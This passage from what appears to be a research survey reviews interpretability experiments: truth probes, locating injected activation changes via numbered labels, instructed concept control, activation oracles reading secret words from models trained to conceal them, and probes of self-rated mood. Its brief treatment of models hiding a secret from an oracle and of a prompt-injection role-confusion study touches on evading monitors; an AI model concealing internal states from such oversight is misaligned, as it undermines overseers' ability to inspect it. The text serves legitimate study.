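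- To separate truth from likelihood, they showed the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation.
- To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they had the model play someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- To separate truth from obedience, they asked for an answer in square brackets and compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets.

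All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. All the probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the choice of examples probably matters more here than the wording of a follow-up question. Training on identical text may still not isolate the intended property. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained probes on the same text inside different role tags, such as user or tool tags, and found that the text's style outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

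## Numbered labels for locating an altered passage

Some researchers deliberately change a model's activations and test whether the model can detect the change. They usually do this by *injection*, adding a vector to the activations at chosen tokens. Unlike an instruction to think about a concept, an injection leaves the text unchanged, so a correct report must depend on the activations. This literature calls the ability to detect such changes *introspection*.

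Asking a model whether it noticed an alteration is unreliable. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2025) altered a sentence inside Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. At one setting, the injection raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19. It raised it by almost the same amount (3.22) when the correct answer was plainly no, as when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

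They therefore showed the model ten sentences labelled "SENTENCE 1:" to "SENTENCE 10:", altered one, and asked for its number. A general push towards "yes" cannot help with this task. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% by chance.

The labels give the model a way to answer, but like entity tags, they are also extra tokens that can pick up information from the text. Because of the causal mask, altering sentence 4 cannot change the activations at "SENTENCE 4:", which comes before it. It can change those at "SENTENCE 5:", so any label that holds information about an alteration must come after the altered sentence.

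### Nine sentences and an external probe

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues compared the answers of OLMo 3 32B with those of a probe. The model's developers have published its weights from many stages of training. The prompt warned that sentences might be altered "from the inside", listed nine short labelled sentences, and ended with "Which sentence was altered? Answer: SENTENCE" and a space.

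The researchers altered each of the nine sentences in turn, adding one vector to every word of the sentence but not to its label. Half of the vectors represented concepts, such as volcanoes, and half were random.

The model's answer was its highest-scoring digit from 1 to 9. The linear probe had nine possible outputs and took as input the activation at the final space, where the model was due to give the digit. The table shows accuracy in percent for vectors four times as long as a typical activation, with the probe at layer 24. Chance accuracy is 11.1%.

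| Stage of training | Layer altered | Probe | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

Early in training, a probe could easily read the altered passage's location from the activations, but the model could not report it. Even before this training began, the probe scored 37.2%. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers.

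Rubin and colleagues also removed the introduction, the question and the answer prompt, but kept the sentence labels. They added unrelated text after the list and read activations at line breaks in that text. In three networks with random weights, using random vectors twice as long as before, a probe scored 31.5% right after the list and 21.5% after 256 more tokens. With no alteration, it scored 11.5% and 10.9%, so the location signal does not require a trained network or a question.

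The trained model's results are harder to interpret. Its probe scored 53.0% immediately after the list at the earlier strength, but it also scored 14.3% when nothing had been altered, and the researchers could not explain why this second score was above chance.

The closest experiment to a test without labels applied frozen probes from the random networks to new sentences, with and without numbering. Accuracy was 20.6% to 28.9% with numbering and 11.1% to 12.2% without it. The drop could mean that the labels carry the signal, but removing them also shortens the text and changes every distance to the read position. The probes were also trained only on numbered lists, so one trained on unnumbered lists might still find the location.

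### How a favourite label distorts accuracy

A model may prefer some labels whether or not their sentences are altered. In an invented example, a model gives the labels of three unaltered sentences scores of 2, 0 and 0. Altering a sentence adds 1 to its label's score.

| Altered sentence | Label scores | Answer | Scores minus baseline | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
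| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

Without the correction, the model always answers 1. If a researcher alters sentence 1 in 60 of 100 trials and sentences 2 and 3 in 20 each, the model's accuracy is 60%, although chance is 33%. A second model that has the same bias toward 1 but doesn't react to alterations would also score 60%. Subtracting the baseline raises the first model's accuracy to 100% and leaves the second with three equal scores, which give no basis for choosing a sentence.

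Altering every sentence equally often prevents the inflation, because both models then score 33%. But it hides that the first model's scores contain the right answer, which only the subtraction recovers.

The subtraction assumes that an alteration doesn't change the preference. If altering any sentence also added 1.5 to label 3, the corrected answer would always be 3. One fix would be to subtract the average scores over alterations of all three sentences instead of the scores without an alteration.

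Hahami and colleagues subtracted a baseline in a simpler test, where the model had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. They also ran each pair again with the strengths swapped. Accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% by chance. In the ten-sentence test, they altered every position equally often but did not subtract a baseline.

Renaming the labels may not remove a model's preference, because the preference can be for a position in the list. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a model choose among images and replaced the letters A to D with arbitrary two-character codes. The model still picked the first image in 51.8% of cases, whereas an even choice would give 27.8%. Averaging over positions works better. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) moved the correct option of legal multiple-choice questions through all four positions and found that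 one model with a clear preference for one position averaged 27.1% accuracy, indistinguishable from chance.

### Ten positions with nothing altered

Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, checked for such preferences before altering anything. They listed ten words with the labels "TOKEN 0:" to "TOKEN 9:", asked which one contained the injection, and began the model's reply with "It is located in TOKEN". They recorded the probability the model gave each digit, and moved every word through all ten positions to see which words and positions the model favoured.

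They used this check to choose the words, not to correct the scores. They dropped words that the model strongly favoured and preferred groups of ten words with similar average probabilities. Averaging over arrangements evens out preferences for words, but a preference for a digit such as 7 could remain. The baseline also would not match the main test exactly, because the main prompt is worded differently and allows the answer "none".

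In the main test, the researchers altered one word at a time and tried several kinds of label. Shuffled labels appear in random order, so the first word might follow "TOKEN 7:". The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model named the altered position.

| Labels | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, in order | 48.3 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| Letters, in order | 62.1 | 45.8 | 70.5 |
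| Number words, in order | 65.3 | 55.5 | 82.1 |
| Digits, shuffled | 44.5 | 35.7 | 62.4 |
| Letters, shuffled | 49.2 | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| Number words, shuffled | 57.5 | 27.2 | 39.0 |

The researchers altered all ten positions equally often, so a model that favoured one label regardless of the alteration could score at most 10%. Every score is well above that, which shows that the models responded to the alteration. But the choice of labels changed accuracy by up to 45 points in a single model, so a score from one set of labels is weak evidence of how well that model can locate alterations in general. The scores also come from favourable cases, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

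Preferences still appeared when no passage had been altered. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" for only 4 of 30 prompts and named a position for the other 26.

In this test, the models located random vectors of the same length with only 0% to 6.7% accuracy. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected and not merely to the presence of a disturbance. In the November study, however, OLMo located random vectors in 32.6% of cases at layer 6, compared with 42.8% for concepts. The results could differ because Zou and colleagues altered one word instead of a sentence, chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, and allowed the answer "none", which the models usually gave after a random vector.

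### Reading the next label

Zou and colleagues also traced how the models choose a position, and found one or two attention heads in each model whose outputs mattered most for naming the correct one. When a word was altered, these heads attended more to the token right after it than to the word itself. In this prompt, that token is the "TOKEN" that begins the next label, or a line break after the last word.

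To test whether this attention matters, the researchers altered one word and forced the heads to attend only to the token after a different word. The table shows how often the models then gave each answer, in percent, averaged over the six kinds of label.

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before the forced token | 63.2 | 70.0 | 36.0 |
| Position actually altered | 1.6 | 3.9 | 27.6 |
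| "None" | 32.9 | 17.9 | 30.8 |

The models often named an unaltered word, so the information these heads read at the next label must include which position has just passed. This also worked with shuffled labels, where the models named the label shown in the text rather than its place in the list.

The simplest explanation for why the heads attend to the right token in an ordinary trial is that the alteration changes the key at the next label. Zou and colleagues found support for this in a different group of 32 heads, which influence whether the model reports any position at all. Removing the effect of changed keys from those heads lowered Gemma's accuracy from 83.7% to 58.2%, while removing the effect of changed queries lowered it only to 83.1%. They removed the key changes at all positions at once, so this does not prove that the changes at the labels were responsible.

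These results are the best evidence that labels do more than offer a way to answer. But "TOKEN" may matter only because it comes next, and any other token in its place might have the same effect. A model could also locate the altered sentence more directly, by attending to its words. When Hahami and colleagues altered one of five sentences at layer 2 of Llama, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the words of the altered sentence. They compared attention only between sentences, so the result does not show whether the labels drew even more.

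### Dropout and noise

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used alterations that have no meaning. For one of two sentences labelled A and B, they altered the attention and MLP outputs at every layer with either *dropout*, which sets random entries of a vector to zero and scales up the rest, or noise, which adds a random number to every entry. The April 2026 version of the paper covers four models, and the current version covers eight. All eight located strong enough alterations with an accuracy of about 80% or more, and most reached 100%.

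The main control kept the labels and the alteration but asked a different question, such as which sentence was about animals. If the alteration simply made the models more likely to name the altered sentence, they would be right only half the time. Accuracy on the control question stayed at 95% or more over a range of alteration strengths at which the models could already locate the alteration.

They also tested whether altered sentences stood out by seeming improbable, but in most models altering the second sentence made it more probable. The models also succeeded without being told to expect an alteration, when given only the two sentences and the question. All of these controls kept the labels.

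With no alteration, most models' accuracy was at chance, but this doesn't rule out a label preference, because a model that always answered "A" would also be right half the time. Olmo fell below chance after weak alterations because it answered "neither", a preference that appeared only because the researchers let the model choose any word.

A strong preference did appear when they asked which kind of alteration they had applied. At the weakest strengths, Qwen3-32B correctly identified 95.8% of dropout cases but only 4.4% of noise cases, because it almost always answered "dropout". When they renamed the options "masking" and "jitter", it preferred neither, and its accuracy on noise rose from 14.5% to 86.7%. Unrelated pairs such as "X" and "Y" did not produce this pattern, so the meaning of the names mattered.

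### Moving or removing the labels

Renaming or shuffling labels can show whether a result depends on their names or order. It cannot show whether information gathers at them, because the new labels occupy the same places. Other changes could:

- **Moved labels.** A researcher could put a neutral word between each item and the next label. If the heads that Zou and colleagues found then attended to the neutral word, being the next token would matter more than being a label.
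- **Absent labels.** Replacing every label with the same filler of equal length would keep all distances unchanged. If a newly trained probe still found the altered sentence, the location signal would not need numbered labels. The model could answer by repeating the sentence's first word. Simply deleting the labels would be a worse test, partly because it could put a different word in first position, which was enough to change the result in the "1." prefix test.
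- **Blocked labels.** A researcher could leave the text alone and stop later tokens from attending to the labels after the altered sentence. Rubin and colleagues did something broader in their runs without a question. They blocked all attention from later tokens to the altered words after the injection, and the alteration's effect on later activations disappeared completely. This had to happen, because attention is the only route between positions. Blocking only the labels would show how much of the signal passes through them.

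## Asking a model to think about a concept or rate its own state

In most of the cases so far, researchers wanted to remove the effect of the added text. When they tell a model to think about a concept, they want to measure that effect, so they change the instruction, keep the written reply the same and compare the activations. When they ask a model to rate its own mood, the effect is a problem again, because they want to know what state the model was in before the question.

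### One sentence, two instructions

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write only a given sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly". One version of the prompt also told the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. Another told it not to think about that word. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations at the tokens of the written sentence matched a direction for aquariums.

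Both prompts mention aquariums and the reply has the same words in each case, so any difference in its activations must come from the rest of the instruction. The input contains the sentence twice, first in the request and then in the reply. The first copy comes before the instruction, so the causal mask keeps its activations identical under both prompts, and only the second copy's activations can differ.

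Lindsey made the direction by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums", taking the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracting the mean activation for 100 other words in the same template. This removes the template's marker effect but not the template's interaction with the word. At that token the model is also about to talk about aquariums, so the direction may represent preparation to talk about them as well as the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that these vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one.

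In Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the match was strong when the model was told to think about aquariums and much weaker, though still slightly above zero, when it was told not to. Every Claude model tested showed this difference. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept faded to its baseline level by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the written text.

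### Small models and leftover traces

A 2026 replication used the same prompts with 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. In all of them, the reading for the concept after "think about" was above the baseline, which was the range of readings for unrelated concepts. After "don't think about", readings were near the baseline but often slightly positive. The gap between readings for the two instructions showed no clear trend with model size, although each family had few models.

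*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The models wrote the sentence themselves, and the researchers kept copies with a similarity score of at least 0.85, so the text was nearly but not always identical. All the models could strengthen the concept in their activations on request. When told not to think about it, most could lower it to about the level measured with no thinking instruction.

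Some models still showed a trace of the forbidden concept. In nine models, the researchers set linear probes to flag 1% of the runs without an instruction. The probes flagged 5% to 21% of the runs with "do not think about". Both this trace and the effect of "think about" were strongest at punctuation and at words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have more spare capacity, because copying a noun or verb correctly constrains its activation more tightly.

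The trace resembles what happens when people try not to think of a white bear, but it may arise simply because "do not think about bread" names the concept and the prompt without an instruction does not. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would carry a little information about the word to every later token. A better baseline for suppression would therefore include the word but no instruction about whether to think about it.

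### Subtracting the mean in Gemma 3

Lindsey and the replication both measured cosine similarity, which massive activations like those in Gemma 3 can distort. Subtracting the mean over other words removes most of the massive activations' contribution to the concept vector, but even a small remainder matters when the activations compared with that vector have a very large entry.

Suppose an activation has three entries, one with a massive value, one for the concept and one for everything else in the sentence. Let the activation be (1000, 5, 10) after "think" and (1000, 1, 10) after "don't think". The concept vector should be (0, 10, 0), but it has an accidental remainder of 2 or −2 in the first entry. The table shows the cosine similarities before and after subtracting a mean activation of (1000, 0, 0).

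| Concept vector | Think, before | Don't think, before | Think, after | Don't think, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 10, 0) | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| (−2, 10, 0) | −0.191 | −0.195 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Before the subtraction, the instruction changes the similarity by 0.004, while the remainder changes it by 0.39. After the subtraction, the remainder has no effect and the instruction's effect is obvious.

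The replication estimated the mean from 50 prompts that asked the model only to copy a sentence, so the correction contained no information about the concepts. The results for Gemma 3 were very noisy without the correction, but the other model families did not need it.

Kowalski and colleagues used a different measure, the *projection*, which equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the length of the activation. A constant part of the activation adds the same amount to every projection, so it cancels when they subtract the projection measured without an instruction. But a projection can also change only because the activation's length changes. If an instruction made every activation 20% longer without changing its direction, a positive projection would rise by 20% and the cosine similarity would stay the same. Reporting both measures would reveal such cases.

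### Control or a different prompt?

Lindsey describes these results as intentional control of internal states. Critics offer a plainer explanation, that different prompts produce different representations. A model told to think about bread at strength 4 might store "side topic: bread, strength: 4" and keep this as it writes. A model told not to think about bread must also store the word, as something to avoid. If it stored the word along a different direction, the usual measurement would miss it, so a low reading would not mean that the concept was absent.

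One reply is that following the instruction in this way is what control means here, so the disagreement is partly about the word. Several comparisons still help to show what the models are doing:

- **Mentioning the word.** Lindsey tried pairs of prompts that only mentioned the concept in a positive or negative phrase, such as "I often think about" and "I don't often think about". The gap was much smaller or absent. Positive or negative wording near the concept is therefore not enough to produce the full effect.
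- **Changing who thinks.** A promise of reward if "you" think about the word, compared with a threat of punishment, produced almost the same gap in Opus 4.1 as the direct instructions did. The replication also tested a version in which the reward or punishment depended on whether "I" think about it, meaning the user. The gap was much smaller, although little else in the prompt had changed.
- **Strength and timing.** Most models in the benchmark of Kowalski and colleagues produced stronger readings as the requested intensity rose from 1 to 4. They could also strengthen the concept in a chosen part of the sentence, most reliably at the end. A constant trace left by the word could not do this, but a stored instruction could.
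- **Choosing a layer.** No model could limit the concept to a layer named in the prompt. Models could adjust how much and when, as they might in ordinary writing, but could not follow an instruction about their own internal structure. Kowalski and colleagues doubt that this should be expected of a model, since later layers cannot change the output of earlier ones.

These results rule out the simplest version of the critics' explanation, in which any positive or negative phrase about the concept has the same effect. They don't rule out a stored description of the task, and they give no reason to think that the models monitor their own activations. Lindsey proposes that the instruction marks certain words as worth attending to, using a mechanism that models developed for writing about an assigned topic. The effect in a model with 270 million parameters fits such a simple mechanism, and Lindsey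 says that this experiment may not require introspection.

When told "don't think" about a concept, a model may still represent it along another direction. To test this, researchers could train one probe to identify the forbidden concept from the activations of the copied sentence, and another on prompts that merely mention the concept. If the first probe did much better, the model would be representing the concept in a form that the usual direction misses.

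### A fixed reply from a model with a secret word

In these experiments, the concept always appears in the prompt. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied concepts that were absent from the prompt and, in one condition, from the reply as well. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Cooperative models gave clues without saying the word, and strict models refused attempts to extract it.

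The researchers recorded activations over each model's reply and passed them to an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They asked the oracle for the secret word. The activations came from three main conditions:

1. The prompt asked for a hint, and the model wrote its own reply.
2. The prompt asked the model to think about the word without revealing it, and the model wrote its own reply.
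3. The prompt asked for a hint, and the researchers supplied a neutral reply such as "I understand."

The table shows how often, in percent, the oracle named the exact word, averaged over five secret words. Some of the models were trained only on the game, and others were also trained on ordinary conversations.

| Model and training | Hint, own reply | Think, own reply | Hint, fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
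| Cooperative, game only | 94 | 82 | 68 |
| Cooperative, mixed | 78 | 48 | 84 |
| Strict, game only | 44 | 20 | 2 |
| Strict, mixed | 42 | 18 | 3 |

The reply "I understand." contains no clue to the concept, so the high scores for cooperative models in the last column must come from their activations rather than its wording. The difference between the first two columns is harder to interpret because changing the prompt also changed what the models wrote, and a hint about a leaf, for example, is likely to describe a leaf.

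The fixed reply always followed the same request for a hint, so the study doesn't show how the prompt alone affects the activations. The oracle never named the word after unrelated questions, such as sums, but the reply was different in those cases too. Using "I understand." as the reply both to a request to think about the word and to a sum would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the reply. If the oracle could still name the word after the sum, the prompt would not need to mention a secret.

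The low scores for strict models do not prove that their activations lack the word either. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained an oracle on activations from a cooperative model with a particular secret, its success with that word after a fixed reply fell from 68% to below 1%. Yet linear probes perfectly distinguished models with different secrets using their fixed-reply activations. The probes may have recognized each separately trained model rather than its word, but the drop shows that an oracle's failure can come from the oracle itself.

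### Reading a state before and after a rating

Researchers also ask models to rate their own states, for example in assessments of AI welfare. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested whether these ratings reflect the state a model was in before the question. Eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

After every reply, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and added a question such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They also asked about interest, focus and impulsivity. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gave 5 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30%, its rating would be 5.3.

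Happiness probes were built by comparing activations from replies written under instructions to be happy or sad. Each entry of the difference was divided by its variance, because one entry in Gemma 3 would otherwise dominate. Without this step, the probes could fail or even reverse over whole ranges of layers.

They used the probes at four places:

| Reading | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|
| Prior | average over the model's reply |
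| Start | the token that opens that reply |
| Next | the token that opens the following reply, after the user's real next message |
| Post | the token that opens the answer to the rating question |

The last three are *turn headers*, the fixed tokens that open the model's turn in the chat format. Every conversation contains them, so a researcher can read activations there without adding anything. Next and Post use the same kind of token at the same point in the conversation and differ only in the preceding user message. Next therefore serves as a template-swapped control for Post, although the two messages differ in length.

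### Validating the probes

The researchers first added or subtracted each probe's direction in the activations while the models wrote. Another language model then judged which of two replies sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. It picked the intended reply in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state, where chance is 50%.

In a second test, Martorell and Bianchi told the models to respond in the happiest way possible or the opposite, and did the same for the other states. They then deleted the instruction and ran the finished reply through the model again. The probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly in 31. Because the instruction was gone, the differences must have come from the reply itself. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may therefore measure the mood the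 text expresses rather than a separate state.

The probes came from averages over whole replies, so the researchers also checked that they worked at a single header token. The score at the header that opens a reply had a significant positive correlation with the score over the reply itself in 29 of the 32 combinations, with median correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 for the four states. This supports using the probes at headers before ordinary replies, but it does not show that they measure mood equally well when the model is about to answer with a single digit.

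### What asking for a rating changed

The rating question shifted the probe scores at the header by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their values after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them by the same median amount. The table shows the average shifts in standard deviations.

| State | After a question about that state | After a question about length |
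|---|---|---|
| Happiness | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Interest | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Focus | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Impulsivity | +3.0 | +2.7 |

A question about length probably doesn't make models unhappy and bored. All the questions asked for a single digit, so much of the shift may come from preparing to give one. A control question with a one-digit answer but no rating, such as how many legs a spider has, would help test this. Asking for a one-word answer would show whether the shift depends on the digit or only on the answer being short.

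The effect of asking about the model's state also depended partly on the conversation. Scores at the headers of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation was only 0.12 between the header after the question and the header after the real next message. Adding the same amount to every score, or shrinking them all by the same factor, would have left the correlation unchanged.

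Asking the model to rate its own state, like asking it a question about lying, changes what happens at a new position. The activations from the earlier reply stay the same, and the model can still attend to them when it produces the rating.

### Whether the rating reflects the earlier state

A rating could still be accurate if the model based it on the earlier reply. Martorell and Bianchi measured how many standard deviations the rating changed when the probe score was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for trends over the conversation. The last column uses the probe at the header after the question about length.

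| State | Prior | Start | Next | Post | Post, length question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The ratings had little connection with probe scores taken before the question. Over ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probe scores for the replies fell. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply strengthened the connection between its ratings and that reply's probe scores by at most 0.05.

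The link is stronger at Post, but this is partly expected because the model computes the rating from the activations at that token. The link is also not specific to the right state. A rating is linked most strongly to its own probe, rather than to one of the other three, in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

To test causation, the researchers added or subtracted a probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the start of the answer. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3B, altering only the last reply barely affected the rating, even though it moved that reply's probe score by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation. Altering only the question and the start of the answer in the same model produced 68% to 104% of the full effect.

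In that model, the rating thus depended mostly on activations that did not exist until someone asked for it.
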